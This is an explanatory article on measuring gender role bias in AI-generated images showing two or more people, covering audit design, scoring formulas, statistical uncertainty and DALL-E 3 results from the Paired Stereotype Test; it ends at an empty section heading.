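# Gender bias in AI-generated images of people together: roles, relationships and how they are audited

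## What does gender bias mean when a picture shows several people?

Gender bias in AI-generated images is a systematic difference in how often, in which roles and in what manner an image generator depicts men and women. These generators are text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description called a prompt. The first ones with realistic output opened to the public in 2022, and their pictures follow familiar stereotypes. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) gives the usual example that "a carpenter" mostly yields men and "a nurse" mostly yields women, though neither prompt mentions gender.

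Most of what researchers know about this bias comes from pictures of one person. A picture of two or more people also shows how the model divides roles among them. One person may lead while another assists, or one may hold a child while another looks on. These roles can favour one gender even when men and women appear in equal numbers.

### From prompt to picture

Most text-to-image models with published designs are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image. Given the prompt "a CEO and an assistant in an office", a text encoder first converts the words into lists of numbers that the image network can use. FLUX.1-dev, an open model that appears in many audits, has two encoders. One condenses the whole prompt into 768 numbers, and the other keeps the text as a sequence.

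A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write image generation as x = G(c, s), where x is the image, c is the prompt and s is the seed. Changing the seed gives a new picture for the same prompt. If two prompts differ by a single word and run with the same seed, they start from the same noise, so that word accounts for the difference between the pictures.

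The model then removes the noise in a series of denoising steps. At each step the network takes the current noisy image and the encoded prompt as input and predicts the direction in which the image should change. In FLUX the update is

x(t − Δt) = x(t) − Δt · v(x(t), t, c)

where v is the predicted direction, c is now the encoded prompt, and t falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön ran FLUX.1-dev with 21 steps and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, another open model, with 28. The calculation works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands the result into pixels at the end. The layout settles in the first few steps and the detail comes later. All the people in a scene therefore take shape together, out of one field of noise. There is no stage at which the model finishes the CEO and starts on the assistant.

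The account of image generation as a series of denoising steps fits the open models that researchers can inspect, but it may not fit every commercial product. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT's image generator at the time as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. OpenAI later declined to specify the method behind its Images 2.0 model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

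### What the prompt leaves open

A prompt of ordinary length omits most of what a picture has to contain. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives several examples. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a cutting instrument without naming one, and "a wedding" implies at least two people. English grammar does not require a writer to give anyone's gender, so "a boss addressing workers" is a complete description. A realistic picture can hardly leave the boss's gender open, though Hutchinson and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid showing gender, which are to show the person from behind or to draw a stick figure.

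The CEO-and-assistant prompt leaves open each person's gender, who sits and who stands, who holds the notebook, who is talking, and whether the camera looks up at either of them. The model tends to settle these details using correlations in its training data. *A Friendly Face* (2023), a study of how generators respond to prompts about personality traits, describes this as having to "fill in the blanks" with cultural knowledge learned from that data. If bosses in the training pictures are mostly men, the model is likely to produce a masculine boss.

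Bias is a property of the distribution the pictures come from, so one picture of a male CEO with a female assistant is no evidence of it. Many real offices look like that, and any single picture has to show somebody. Audits therefore generally run each prompt many times before comparing the results. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, looks for stable differences across repeated sampling.

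### Who appears, who gets which role, and how the picture shows them

The simplest way to audit a set of pictures is to count who appears in it. A headcount is enough to detect what Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) call representational bias, in which women or minorities are scarcer in the pictures than in society. OpenAI's system card for the 2025 ChatGPT image generator reports that 79% of the people were male when the prompt described an individual, and 56% when it described a group. The group result is close to balanced, but it doesn't show who would lead if the people in a picture had different job titles. One of the group prompts that OpenAI quotes asks for "three construction workers", which gives everyone the same job.

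How the picture shows each person is a separate matter. Weinmann and colleagues call stereotyped portrayal presentational bias. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) had already applied this distinction to 15,300 images from DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI model. Chakraborty and colleagues study a stricter version, depiction bias, in which the prompt names the gender. If a user asks for a woman firefighter and gets one, counting women and men won't reveal any bias, but her posture, gaze or activity may still differ from those of the man the model draws for the matching prompt. Camera position can matter too. Hutchinson and colleagues note that filmmakers use low angles to make a subject look powerful.

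Role skew is a systematic link between gender and the role, rank or task that a person has within an image. Auditors can partly measure it with single portraits by comparing a batch of CEOs with a batch of assistants. However, single portraits cannot show how two people in the same image rank relative to each other. A model that draws many women for the prompt "a CEO" may draw fewer female CEOs when the prompt also includes an assistant, and testing for this requires images that show both people.

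Tang and colleagues built an audit around this separation. They asked seven recent models for pictures of emergencies, such as a drowning or an apartment fire, and labelled the person in danger and the nearest bystander in each picture. They measure demographic bias (who is present) separately from behavioural bias (who helps, who needs help, who stays passive). Behaviour can overlap with depiction, since a bystander's outstretched arm is part of their posture and also shows them as a rescuer.

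### Perceived gender

Researchers who audit generated images refer to perceived gender, the gender that a human or a classifier reads from a figure's appearance. A generated figure has no identity apart from its appearance, so there is nothing to check the label against, whereas a real person in a photograph could be asked. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that, while it is good practice to let real people identify their own gender, labelling invented people by appearance is more acceptable because it carries no risk of misidentifying anybody.

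The gender labels are usually binary, which keeps the arithmetic simple but leaves non-binary people out of the results. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) covers 36 papers, of which only 6 went beyond two genders. Girrbach and colleagues say they use two categories because current generators do not produce features that clearly indicate a non-binary gender, and because the labelling models rarely assign a non-binary label.

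Gender is harder to label when a picture shows several people. Girrbach and colleagues cropped each person out of the image before passing the crop to a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about what a picture shows. Given the whole image, the model may infer gender from the surroundings or confuse one person with another. If it labels someone a woman because that person is carrying the coffee, the labels already contain the stereotype that the audit is meant to measure.

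### A hundred pictures of a CEO and an assistant

Suppose a model produces 100 pictures of two people from the prompt "a CEO and an assistant", and in every picture the CEO is a man and the assistant is a woman. The numbers are invented, but the pair of roles comes from *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024), whose Paired Stereotype Test prompts image generators for two people in contrasting roles.

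| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Assistant | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| All people | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A headcount uses only the bottom row, and by that measure the model is perfectly balanced. But in the two rows above it, men hold 100% of the CEO roles and 0% of the assistant roles, a gap of 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

The headcount can also be skewed when there is no gap between the roles. If 90 of the CEOs and 90 of the assistants were men, there would be 180 men and 20 women, but women's share would be the same in both roles. Real results can show both a skewed headcount and a gap. When Tang and colleagues left gender out of their emergency prompts, women made up about 14% of the people in danger and 31% of the nearest bystanders. Men were the majority in both roles, and women's share differed by 17 points between them.

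The table of roles and genders does not show which genders appeared together in each picture. That requires the joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of genders across the roles in one image. With two roles and two perceived genders, there are four combinations. Each row below is a possible set of 100 pictures.

| Set of pictures | Two men | Male CEO, female assistant | Female CEO, male assistant | Two women |
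|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always one man and one woman | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Never one man and one woman | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All four pairings equally often | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Adding two of the columns gives the share of men or women in each role. For example, the share of male CEOs is the probability of two men plus the probability of a male CEO with a female assistant. In each of the last three sets, men make up 50% of CEOs and 50% of assistants, so the headcounts are identical and there is no gap between the roles. Yet one set never shows a woman managing a man, and another never shows two women working together. Separate figures for each role cannot distinguish these sets. The emergency results have the same limitation. Women appear in one role in 14% of pictures and in the other in 31%, so the share of pictures in which both people are women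 could be anywhere from 0 to 14%.

Correcting for bias can bring a set of images closer to the one with no mixed pairs. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön point out that many correction methods apply one adjustment to a whole scene. For "a group of nurses", that pushes everyone in the picture in the same direction, so the overall gender balance across many pictures can improve while each picture becomes more uniform. They therefore measure aggregate balance, which pools the people in all the images, separately from within-image diversity, which is how mixed the people are in a single picture.

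The number of gender combinations also doubles with every added role, so a scene with four distinct roles has sixteen. An auditor therefore needs many more pictures to estimate how often each combination occurs.

### Where such pictures appear, and what audits have tested

People generate 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI does not report there how many contain people, let alone several, but the known uses of generated images suggest that many do. Chakraborty and colleagues mention news, textbooks and advertisements, and Girrbach and colleagues add presentation slides and the training data of other AI models. Wan and Chang list advertisements, film frames and game design as work that calls for several people in one image. A textbook picture of a laboratory or an advertisement for office software typically shows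 people doing things together, and readers may infer from it who usually does what.

Audits of pictures showing several people came late, partly because older models had trouble producing them. Wan and Chang (2024) found that earlier studies of gender bias in these models had used only prompts for one individual. They also tried a version of Stable Diffusion 2, but dropped it because it failed to produce two people for most of their paired prompts. Of the 36 papers in a 2024 survey by Wan and colleagues, 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those dealt with occupations. Only one paper, Wan and Chang's own, dealt with power between people.

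Large studies since then have often continued to focus on a single person. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues generated 3.2 million images from prompts about "a person" in everyday situations and kept about 2.3 million for analysis. They removed images that showed nobody or nobody of clear gender, as well as every picture with at least one man and at least one woman. This filter is sensible for studying which activities a model associates with men or with women, but it leaves the largest of these datasets with no evidence on how a generator divides tasks between men and women in the same picture.

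## How is a picture of two or more people audited for gender roles?

To audit images of two or more people for gender roles, an auditor writes prompts, generates the images, finds each person, labels their role and perceived gender, and turns the labels into a score with a margin of error. An audit of single portraits needs one label per picture, the perceived gender of the person in it. If the picture shows a CEO and an assistant, the auditor also has to work out which person is the CEO, and mistakes in doing so can create a false skew in the results or hide a real one.

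### Writing the prompts

A neutral prompt describes everyone in the same way and leaves gender open. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used five neutral templates, which produce prompts such as "A group of 3 lawyers". They combined the templates with 30 occupations, groups of two, three and four people, and ten seeds, giving 4,500 images for each method they tested on each model. Such prompts can show whether a model draws more men or more women for an occupation and whether it mixes them in one picture, but not who gets the senior job, because everyone has the same one.

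Contrasting-role prompts name two different jobs. Wan and Chang's Paired Stereotype Test uses prompts with wording such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". They paired each of 20 stereotypically male occupations with each of 20 stereotypically female ones, and wrote each pair in both orders so that each role appears equally often on each side. This makes 800 prompts. Another 1,152 prompts test rank within one line of work, for example an accounting manager and an assistant.

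An auditor can also do the reverse, naming the people and leaving their roles open. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses 140 prompts that describe two people without specifying which of them has a certain trait or outcome. One prompt involves a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom fails to help with an event. The researchers label each image as biased, counter-biased or neutral, depending on which person it shows in the unflattering role. The study covers seven kinds of bias, including gender.

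For images of one person, Chakraborty and colleagues use pairs of prompts that share a seed and differ only in one gender word. For two people, an auditor could request a female CEO with a male assistant, then swap the genders and compare posture and activity. Because the prompt fixes who holds each job, this tests for bias in how men and women are depicted rather than in which roles they are given.

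### Searching for prompts automatically

Hand-written prompts test only the stereotypes their writers thought of. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the prompts instead, and steer it towards wordings that produce mostly men or mostly women. For group pictures, they instruct the language model to describe several people without names, gendered pronouns or any mention of gender.

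The prompt grows by one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the program considers 100 possible continuations. It feeds each one to the image model with ten different samples of noise and stops partway through denoising. A simple classifier then reads the image network's internal activity and estimates the probability that the finished picture would show the target gender. Each candidate prompt receives the score

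J = log P(prompt) + λ · log(average probability of the target gender)

where P(prompt) is the probability that the language model gives to that wording. This term keeps the prompt natural, and the number λ sets how strongly the search favours the target gender. The program keeps the ten best candidates and extends them again. A prompt of 20 tokens takes about 20,000 passes through the image network, or 2.4 minutes on one high-end processor. The search needs access to the image model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial products.

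In the test on group pictures, which averaged more than three faces each, the language model's unsteered prompts gave 61% male faces. Strongly steering the prompt search towards men raised this to 78%. Strongly steering it towards women raised the female share from 39% to 49%, so even prompts chosen to produce women gave only about as many women as men. Weak steering changed little, giving 64% men when steered towards men and 40% women when steered towards women. The prompts that favoured men included five people with backpacks and maps at the edge of a forest. Those that favoured women included friends around a birthday cake and nurses discussing a patient's file.

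These percentages come from counting faces, so they don't measure roles. The nurse prompt describes one person holding up a chart and another pointing to a graph, but the test did not record the gender of either. The search also targets extremes, so it cannot estimate how often ordinary prompts give skewed pictures. Strong steering also makes the wording less realistic. When Plitsis and colleagues had GPT-5 rate prompts for plausibility, the average fell from 3.76 for unsteered prompts to 2.60 for strongly steered ones.

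### Finding and labelling each person

The auditor discards images with the wrong number of people and locates everyone in the rest. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön run a face detector, crop each face, and pass the crop to FairFace, a classifier that estimates gender, race and age. Cropping keeps the surroundings from influencing the gender label, but a cropped face shows very little about the person's job. The auditor therefore has to get each person's role from another source and match it to the right face.

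Wan and Chang use position to match each figure's role to its gender. Their prompt puts the CEO on the left, so they ask annotators whether the CEO on the left has feminine or masculine traits. Three people label each figure as feminine, masculine or "cannot identify". The researchers measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 for pairs of occupations and 0.92 for pairs of senior and junior roles, almost the same as for single portraits, so a second figure evidently doesn't make gender harder to read.

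### Three scores

Wan and Chang's Stereotype Score (SS) compares the people who match the gender stereotype of their role with those who do not:

SS = 100 × (matching − not matching) / (matching + not matching)

A male CEO and a female assistant both match the stereotype. The score (SS) is 100 if everyone matches, −100 if nobody does, and 0 if half do. When every picture has one CEO and one assistant, SS also equals men's share of the CEOs minus men's share of the assistants, in percentage points.

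Within-image entropy measures how mixed a single picture is. For a picture with n faces and G possible groups, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön define it as

H = −(Σ p_g · log p_g) / log min(n, G)

where p_g is the share of the faces that belong to group g, and an empty group adds nothing. Dividing by the logarithm keeps H between 0 and 1, and the auditor averages it over all pictures. The published version has eight groups, which combine two genders with four racial categories. Two women of different races therefore score 1, and a high value doesn't prove that men and women appear together. With gender alone (G = 2), a pair scores 1 if it has a man and a woman, and 0 otherwise. Three people can't divide equally between two genders, so the highest score for a trio is 0.92.

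The deviation ratio (DR) pools everyone from all the pictures and finds the largest departure from equal shares, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

DR = max over g of |N_g / N − 1/G| / (1 − 1/G)

Here N_g is the number of people in group g and N is the total. With two genders, DR is the difference between the two shares, so 75% men and 25% women gives 0.5. The formula uses equal shares as its reference distribution, so an auditor who prefers labour statistics would need a different formula.

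### Three sets of ten pictures

The table applies these scores to three invented sets of ten CEO-and-assistant pictures, using gender-only entropy.

| Set | Deviation ratio | Within-image entropy | SS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Eight with a male CEO and female assistant, two reversed | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| (b) Five pairs of men, five pairs of women | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Five with a male CEO and female assistant, five reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

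In set (a), 16 people match the stereotype and 4 do not, so SS is 100 × (16 − 4)/20 = 60. In set (b), each pair of men has a matching CEO and a non-matching assistant, and each pair of women has the reverse, so matches and non-matches are equal and SS is 0.

All three sets contain ten men and ten women, so the deviation ratio is 0 for each. It does not detect the male CEOs in (a) or the complete separation of men and women in (b). Entropy detects the separation but gives (a) the highest possible score. SS detects the skew in (a) but gives (b) and (c) the same score, although no woman in (b) works with a man. Girrbach and colleagues' rule of removing pictures that contain both men and women would delete every picture in (a) and (c).

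SS can be 0 even when the pictures contain no women. If all 20 people were men, every CEO would match and no assistant would. Wan and Chang also report SS separately for the two kinds of role, and in this case those scores would be 100 and −100, so the problem would be visible. For pictures with two roles, the joint distribution is the most informative result, and a reader can calculate all three scores from its four counts.

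### How much of a score is chance

Ten pictures are too few to establish that a model is biased. Suppose a model always draws one man and one woman, and is equally likely to make either one the CEO. About 11% of ten-picture audits of this model would show a split of 8 to 2 or worse, in either direction. An auditor who treated the 20 people in set (a) as separate observations would instead calculate the probability of a split of 16 to 4 or worse, which is about 1%.

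The 1% is wrong because two people in one picture come from the same prompt and the same noise, so they are not independent observations. In a mixed pair, if the CEO is a man then the assistant must be a woman, so the assistant's label adds no information. Counting people can also overstate the uncertainty. If a model only ever draws same-gender pairs, as in set (b), every picture contributes 0 to SS, so the score cannot vary.

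In a bootstrap, the auditor repeatedly draws a random sample of the audit's pictures, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön use 1,000 such resamples for the deviation ratio. For a score about roles, the unit of observation should be the picture, so each draw should take a whole picture and keep the people in it together.

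Small samples also inflate the deviation ratio (DR), because departures towards men and towards women both count as positive. A perfectly balanced model would have an average DR of about 0.18 on samples of 20 independent people, so a DR of 0.18 from a sample of that size is no evidence of bias.

Repeating an audit shows how noisy its results are. Wan and Chang generated single portraits for 40 occupations three times and got SS values of 20, −5 and 15. Their three runs with pairs of senior and junior roles, at 72 pictures per run, varied less, with values of 17, 21 and 19. They ran the 800 pairs of occupations only once.

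Audits that test occupations individually also need to correct for the number of tests. If an auditor tests 40 occupations at the usual 5% threshold, two will look skewed on average even if none are. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which audited occupations in four Stable Diffusion models but did not test multi-person scenes, has 100 images for each occupation and model. It applies a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings, across its ten tests.

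### Misreading who has which role

Labelling by position assumes that the image model puts people where the prompt says. If the model draws the male CEO on the right and the female assistant on the left, annotators asked about "the CEO on the left" record a female CEO. Random swaps push SS towards zero. With 10% of pictures swapped, the score for set (a) would fall on average from 60 to 48.

A consistent pattern in where a model places people can distort the score more. Suppose a model always makes the CEO a man and always puts the man on the left. Half the prompts ask for the CEO on the right, and in those pictures the annotators would record a woman as CEO. The model would score 0 instead of 100. High agreement between annotators does not prevent this error, because they all answer the same misleading question.

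The alternative is to identify roles from what the picture shows, such as clothing, tools, or who sits behind the desk. This can make the audit circular. Many office scenes contain two people in suits with no clear sign of rank, and a labeller may decide that the man is the CEO because he is a man. A labeller who did this for set (c) would record ten male CEOs and ten female assistants, and SS would rise from 0 to 100 solely because of the labelling.

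Chakraborty and colleagues reduce this risk in single portraits by telling a vision-language model to write "the person" and never to infer gender, competence or status. For pairs, an auditor could similarly get a gender-neutral description of each figure, assign roles from the descriptions, and label gender separately from face crops. Some risk would remain because the model that writes the descriptions still receives the full picture. The auditor should also allow "cannot tell" as an answer for roles.

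### Can software do the labelling?

Human labels are slow and expensive, so most large audits use software. Wan and Chang tested BLIP, an older question-answering model, by asking it for the gender of a named person on the left or right. They compared its answers with human labels using Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. BLIP scored 0.90 on single portraits and 0.06 on pairs, which is almost no agreement. FairFace, which works from detected faces, scored 0.83 on single portraits and 0.89 on pairs. This suggests that BLIP could recognise gender but could not identify which person the question was about.

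Tools have identified gender more accurately in newer tests, but under easy conditions. In 2026, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön generated groups of two to four people using prompts that gave everyone the same gender and race, such as "a group of three Black women". They kept only the images with the right number of faces, 1,832 faces in total. The face classifiers FairFace and DeepFace identified the requested gender for 99.7% and 92.7% of them, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, did so for 99.9%. Because everyone in a picture had the same gender, a tool could confuse two people and still give the right answer. There were also probably few ambiguous faces, because the prompts named the gender.

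These tests cover gender, not roles. To record who plays which role in images from their two-person prompts, Park and colleagues labelled all of the roughly 2,400 images by hand. Annotators agreed almost perfectly in a pilot on 390 images (kappa 0.98), so the researchers had only one person label each image. They call the work time-consuming and leave automatic evaluation to future research. An automatic judge will need to be tested on varied images, because about 93.6% of the open models' images were neutral, and a judge that labelled every image neutral would match the human label for nearly all of them.

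*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark that uses automatic labels throughout, describes these labels as a practical approximation that cannot replace expert judgement in ambiguous or multi-person cases. The sensible compromise for role audits is to have people label a random sample of the audit's own pictures and report how often the software agrees with them, separately for gender and for role.

### Gender bias in the judge

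A vision-language model may also have gender biases about relationships. Xu and Wang (2025) built a benchmark called GENRES to measure them in *From Individuals to Interactions*. Each of its 1,440 items combines a picture of a man and a woman with a text that states their relationship and situation. The model under test writes a short profile of each character and then a story about the two.

The benchmark covers four types of relationship, taken from a theory by Alan Fiske. Communal sharing includes couples, equality matching includes teammates at a programming contest, market pricing includes a consultant and a client, and authority ranking includes a class monitor and a classmate. Half the situations involve conflict and half cooperation. Two annotators checked that the man and woman in each picture were equally prominent and that the picture did not reveal their relationship.

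Xu and Wang had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write stories about a man and a woman. Other language models then judged, among other things, which character had higher status and which was the main character. Among the GPT-4o stories that showed a status difference, women had the higher status in about 63% when Mistral-Small-24B was the judge and about 57% when GLM-4-9B was. All six models made the woman the main character more often than the man. Five of the six also used a larger share of warmth words, as opposed to competence words, for women than for men.

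The choice of judge could reverse a result. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, men had higher status by 3 percentage points with GLM as the judge, but women did by 3.5 with Mistral. Xu and Wang compared the judges with the majority view of four people on 100 stories. Agreement (kappa) on status was 0.68 for GLM and 0.73 for Mistral, but on the main character it was only a little over 0.5 for both.

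In further tests without any picture, all six models still made women the main character more often, so the text was enough to produce this tendency. With a blank picture, all six gave men higher status more often, according to GLM. The researchers also had four of the models write stories about two women or two men. One character took the lead in 69% of the stories about two women and 68% of those about two men, compared with 67% of the mixed stories. Stories therefore tend to have a leading character whatever the genders, and the bias is in which gender gets that role.

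GENRES tests how models write stories, so its figures are not error rates for labelling pictures. It does show that models can be biased towards giving either gender higher status. If the model judging the pictures tends to label women as senior, a set full of male bosses would look more balanced than it is, while the opposite tendency would exaggerate the skew.

### People who do not fit the labels

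Binary labels leave out non-binary people and are hard to apply when a figure's gender is unclear. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models' internal signals for "female" weaken when a person's gender is visually ambiguous. If this also affects the models' answers, automatic labeling will count too many ambiguous figures as men.

Some audits exclude pictures in which a person's gender is unclear. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), three annotators labelled 2,500 images generated from prompts such as "A photo of a doctor". Whenever an annotator was unsure or disagreed, the researchers generated a replacement, until every image had a unanimous label of male or female. *BiasIG* discards an image if its labelling model keeps returning "unknown". The remaining pictures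 are easy to score, but they make the generator seem to mark gender more clearly than it does. Discarding a picture of two people because one person's gender is unclear also removes the other person and the relationship between them from the audit.

If auditors keep figures whose gender is unclear, they have to decide how to score them. Wan and Chang's formula gives +1 to a person who matches the stereotype and −1 to anyone else, with no separate value for "cannot identify". Taken literally, it would count an androgynous CEO as breaking the stereotype, just like a woman. Reporting unclear figures as a third category avoids this, although a picture with two roles then has nine possible combinations instead of four.

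## Do generators make the boss a man and the assistant a woman?

In the main test of this question, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew pairs of people from the same line of work, one senior and one junior. The senior person was a man in 60% of the pictures, and the junior person was a woman in 59%. When it drew two people with different jobs, one stereotyped as male and the other as female, about 74% of the people matched the stereotype. These figures come from the Paired Stereotype Test (PST), which Wan and Chang released in 2024 and published in revised form in 2025 at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. They scored only DALL-E 3, and OpenAI has since released newer image models.

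### Forty occupations in pairs

Wan and Chang took their occupations from earlier research on how language software interprets pronouns, which had used US labour statistics to sort jobs into male and female stereotypes. The 20 male-stereotyped jobs include carpenter, sheriff, lawyer and CEO, and the 20 female-stereotyped jobs include nurse, secretary, editor and accountant. DALL-E 3 drew each of the 400 possible pairs in both orders, which gave 800 pictures showing 1,600 people in total. For comparison, it also drew three single portraits for each job, or 120 in all.

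Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled the figures. They lived in the United States or Britain and earned $0.10 per image.

In the table, a positive Stereotype Score (SS) means that more people match the stereotype of their role than break it. The last two columns convert the scores into the share of men.

| Jobs | SS, alone | SS, in pairs | Men, alone | Men, in pairs |
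|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped | −30 | 49.74 | 35% | 75% |
| Female-stereotyped | 50 | 45 | 25% | 27.5% |
| All | 10 | 47.38 | 30% | 51% |

In the single portraits, DALL-E 3 mostly drew women whatever the job. A woman carpenter counts against the stereotype and a woman nurse counts towards it, so the two lists largely cancel out and the total is only 10. That total accurately measures role skew, because women's share differed by 10 percentage points between the lists, but it doesn't show that 70% of the people were women.

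Men's share of the male-stereotyped jobs was 40 points higher in pairs than in portraits, while their share of the female-stereotyped jobs was only 2.5 points higher. Overall, men went from 30% of the people in portraits to 51% in pairs, so an auditor who looked only at the overall share would have concluded that the pairs were fairer.

Half of the 40 occupations scored below zero in the single portraits, meaning that most of the figures went against the stereotype. In pairs, all 40 occupations scored above zero, from 5 for accountants and writers to 75 for mechanics, movers, sheriffs and secretaries. All three construction workers drawn alone were women, but 34 of the 40 construction workers drawn in pairs were men. Some jobs became less stereotyped in pairs. Every writer drawn alone was a woman, but nearly half of those drawn in pairs were men.

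CEOs were men in 28 of the 40 pictures that showed a CEO, and assistants were women in 28 of the 40 that showed an assistant. But the CEO was paired with 20 different jobs, so only two of the test's 800 pictures showed a CEO with an assistant. The test is good evidence about jobs stereotyped as male or female in general, but it provides almost no evidence about the CEO and assistant pair in the paper's title.

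### 74% of people, or 74% of pictures?

An SS can be converted into the share of people who match the stereotype:

share matching = (100 + SS) / 2 = (100 + 47.38) / 2 = 73.7%

That is 1,179 of the 1,600 people. In the abstract of the published version, Wan and Chang instead report that over 74% of images display gender-occupational bias. This is a different quantity because each image has two people, who may or may not match.

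Of the 800 pictures, 599 showed a man in the male-stereotyped job and 580 showed a woman in the female-stereotyped job. Both people therefore matched the stereotype in at most 580 pictures (72.5%), and possibly in as few as 379 (47%). At least one person matched in at least 599 pictures (74.9%), and possibly in all 800. The abstract's claim is true of images only if a picture counts when just one person matches. It doesn't mean that three quarters of the pictures showed a man in the male-stereotyped job next to a woman in the female-stereotyped one.

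### Seniors and juniors in the same line of work

A lawyer and a secretary differ in both occupation and rank. To test rank separately, Wan and Chang combined each of 36 occupations with a senior title (manager, supervisor, leader or CEO) and a junior one (assistant, employee, worker or intern). They left out four other occupations that already indicate rank, such as manager and assistant.

Using every combination of titles in both orders gives 1,152 prompts, but the researchers picked one senior and one junior title at random for each occupation and generated three pictures for each order, making 216 pictures from 72 prompts. The paper gives its total number of prompts as 1,952 (800 plus 1,152) in one place and 944 in another. The full set of pictures came from 872 prompts (800 plus 72).

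| Rank | SS, alone | SS, in pairs | Men, alone | Men, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | −27.78 | 20.38 | 36% | 60% |
| Junior | 37.04 | 17.60 | 31% | 41% |
| All | 4.62 | 18.98 | 34% | 51% |

Women were again the majority in single portraits of both ranks, so the total was again close to zero. In pairs, men's share rose by 24 points in senior roles and by 10 points in junior roles. The junior roles therefore became less stereotyped, but the total still rose because the change in senior roles was larger.

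This result is much weaker than the one for occupations. Comparing the paper's scores for each occupation alone and in pairs gives a rough check of how much of the rise could be chance. In the test of different jobs, SS rose by an average of 37 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 59. In the test of rank, it rose by an average of 14 points, with an interval of about −4 to 33, which includes no change. The paired score of 19 is more certain, with an interval of about 5 to 33. DALL-E 3's paired images were therefore biased towards male bosses, but it is unclear whether the bias was stronger than in its single portraits.

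Men held the senior role about equally often in male-stereotyped occupations (61%) and female-stereotyped ones (60%). Results for individual occupations varied a lot, as they would with six pictures each. All six pictures of software developers showed a senior man and a junior woman, while the senior nurse was a woman in five of six pictures.

### Did the contrast cause the skew, or just the second person?

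Wan and Chang attribute the higher scores to the contrast between the two roles. In their view, asking for a CEO and an assistant together brings out an association that DALL-E 3 doesn't show when it draws either one alone. But the paired prompts also ask for two people instead of one, and DALL-E 3 may tend to draw one man and one woman whenever it draws a pair.

The rank scores suggest that most of the pictures show one man and one woman. Such a picture affects the senior and junior scores equally, because if the senior matches the stereotype, so does the junior. A picture of two men raises the senior score and lowers the junior one, and a picture of two women does the opposite. The two scores are identical in 29 of the 36 occupations and differ by the minimum, equivalent to one picture, in the other seven. As few as seven of the 216 pictures may therefore show two people of the same gender.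 The number could be higher if pairs of men and pairs of women offset each other within an occupation, but that is unlikely to have happened often with only six pictures per occupation.

Always drawing one man and one woman would not create a role skew by itself, since either of them could be the boss. It would enlarge a small one. Suppose DALL-E 3 chose the two genders separately, with the same probabilities as in its single portraits, and kept only the mixed pairs. For the test of different jobs:

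- The chance of a man in the male-stereotyped job and a woman in the female-stereotyped job is 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.2625.
- The chance of the reverse is 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.1625.
- Among mixed pairs, the stereotyped arrangement makes up 0.2625 / (0.2625 + 0.1625) = 62%, which is an SS of 24.

Mixing genders alone would raise the score from 10 to 24, compared with the 47 that Wan and Chang measured. For rank, it would raise the score from about 5 to 10, compared with the measured 19. Mixing could therefore account for a bit over a third of each increase. These estimates are rough because they treat all the jobs on a list as alike and depend on a small number of portraits, and because the number of mixed pairs in the 800 pictures of different jobs is unknown.

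A control group would separate the two explanations better than arithmetic can. It would consist of pairs in which both jobs have the same gender stereotype, such as a CEO with a lawyer or a nurse with a secretary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CEOs were men in 35% of single portraits, 50% of pictures with a lawyer and 70% of pictures with an assistant. The first 15 points of the increase would come from the presence of a second person, and the other 20 from the contrast between the jobs' stereotypes. Wan and Chang did not generate such pairs. They also do not report how often each combination of genders occurred, which would show directly how many pairs were mixed.

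*Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to controlling for the presence of other people. It compared single portraits of hospital staff with pictures of ten people in the same role, using prompts such as "A photo of ten anesthesiologists" in DALL-E 3, Gemini, Midjourney and Leonardo AI. Most of the single portraits showed men. In the group pictures, the imbalance was smaller for several roles, including the head of an anaesthesia department.

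In that study, adding people brought more women into pictures where men had been the majority, while in the PST, adding a second person brought more men into pictures where women had been the majority. Both changes move towards equal numbers, as they would if generators tended to mix genders. However, the people in the groups of ten all had the same role, so those pictures cannot show how a generator divides a senior and a junior job between a man and a woman.

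### Three portraits per job

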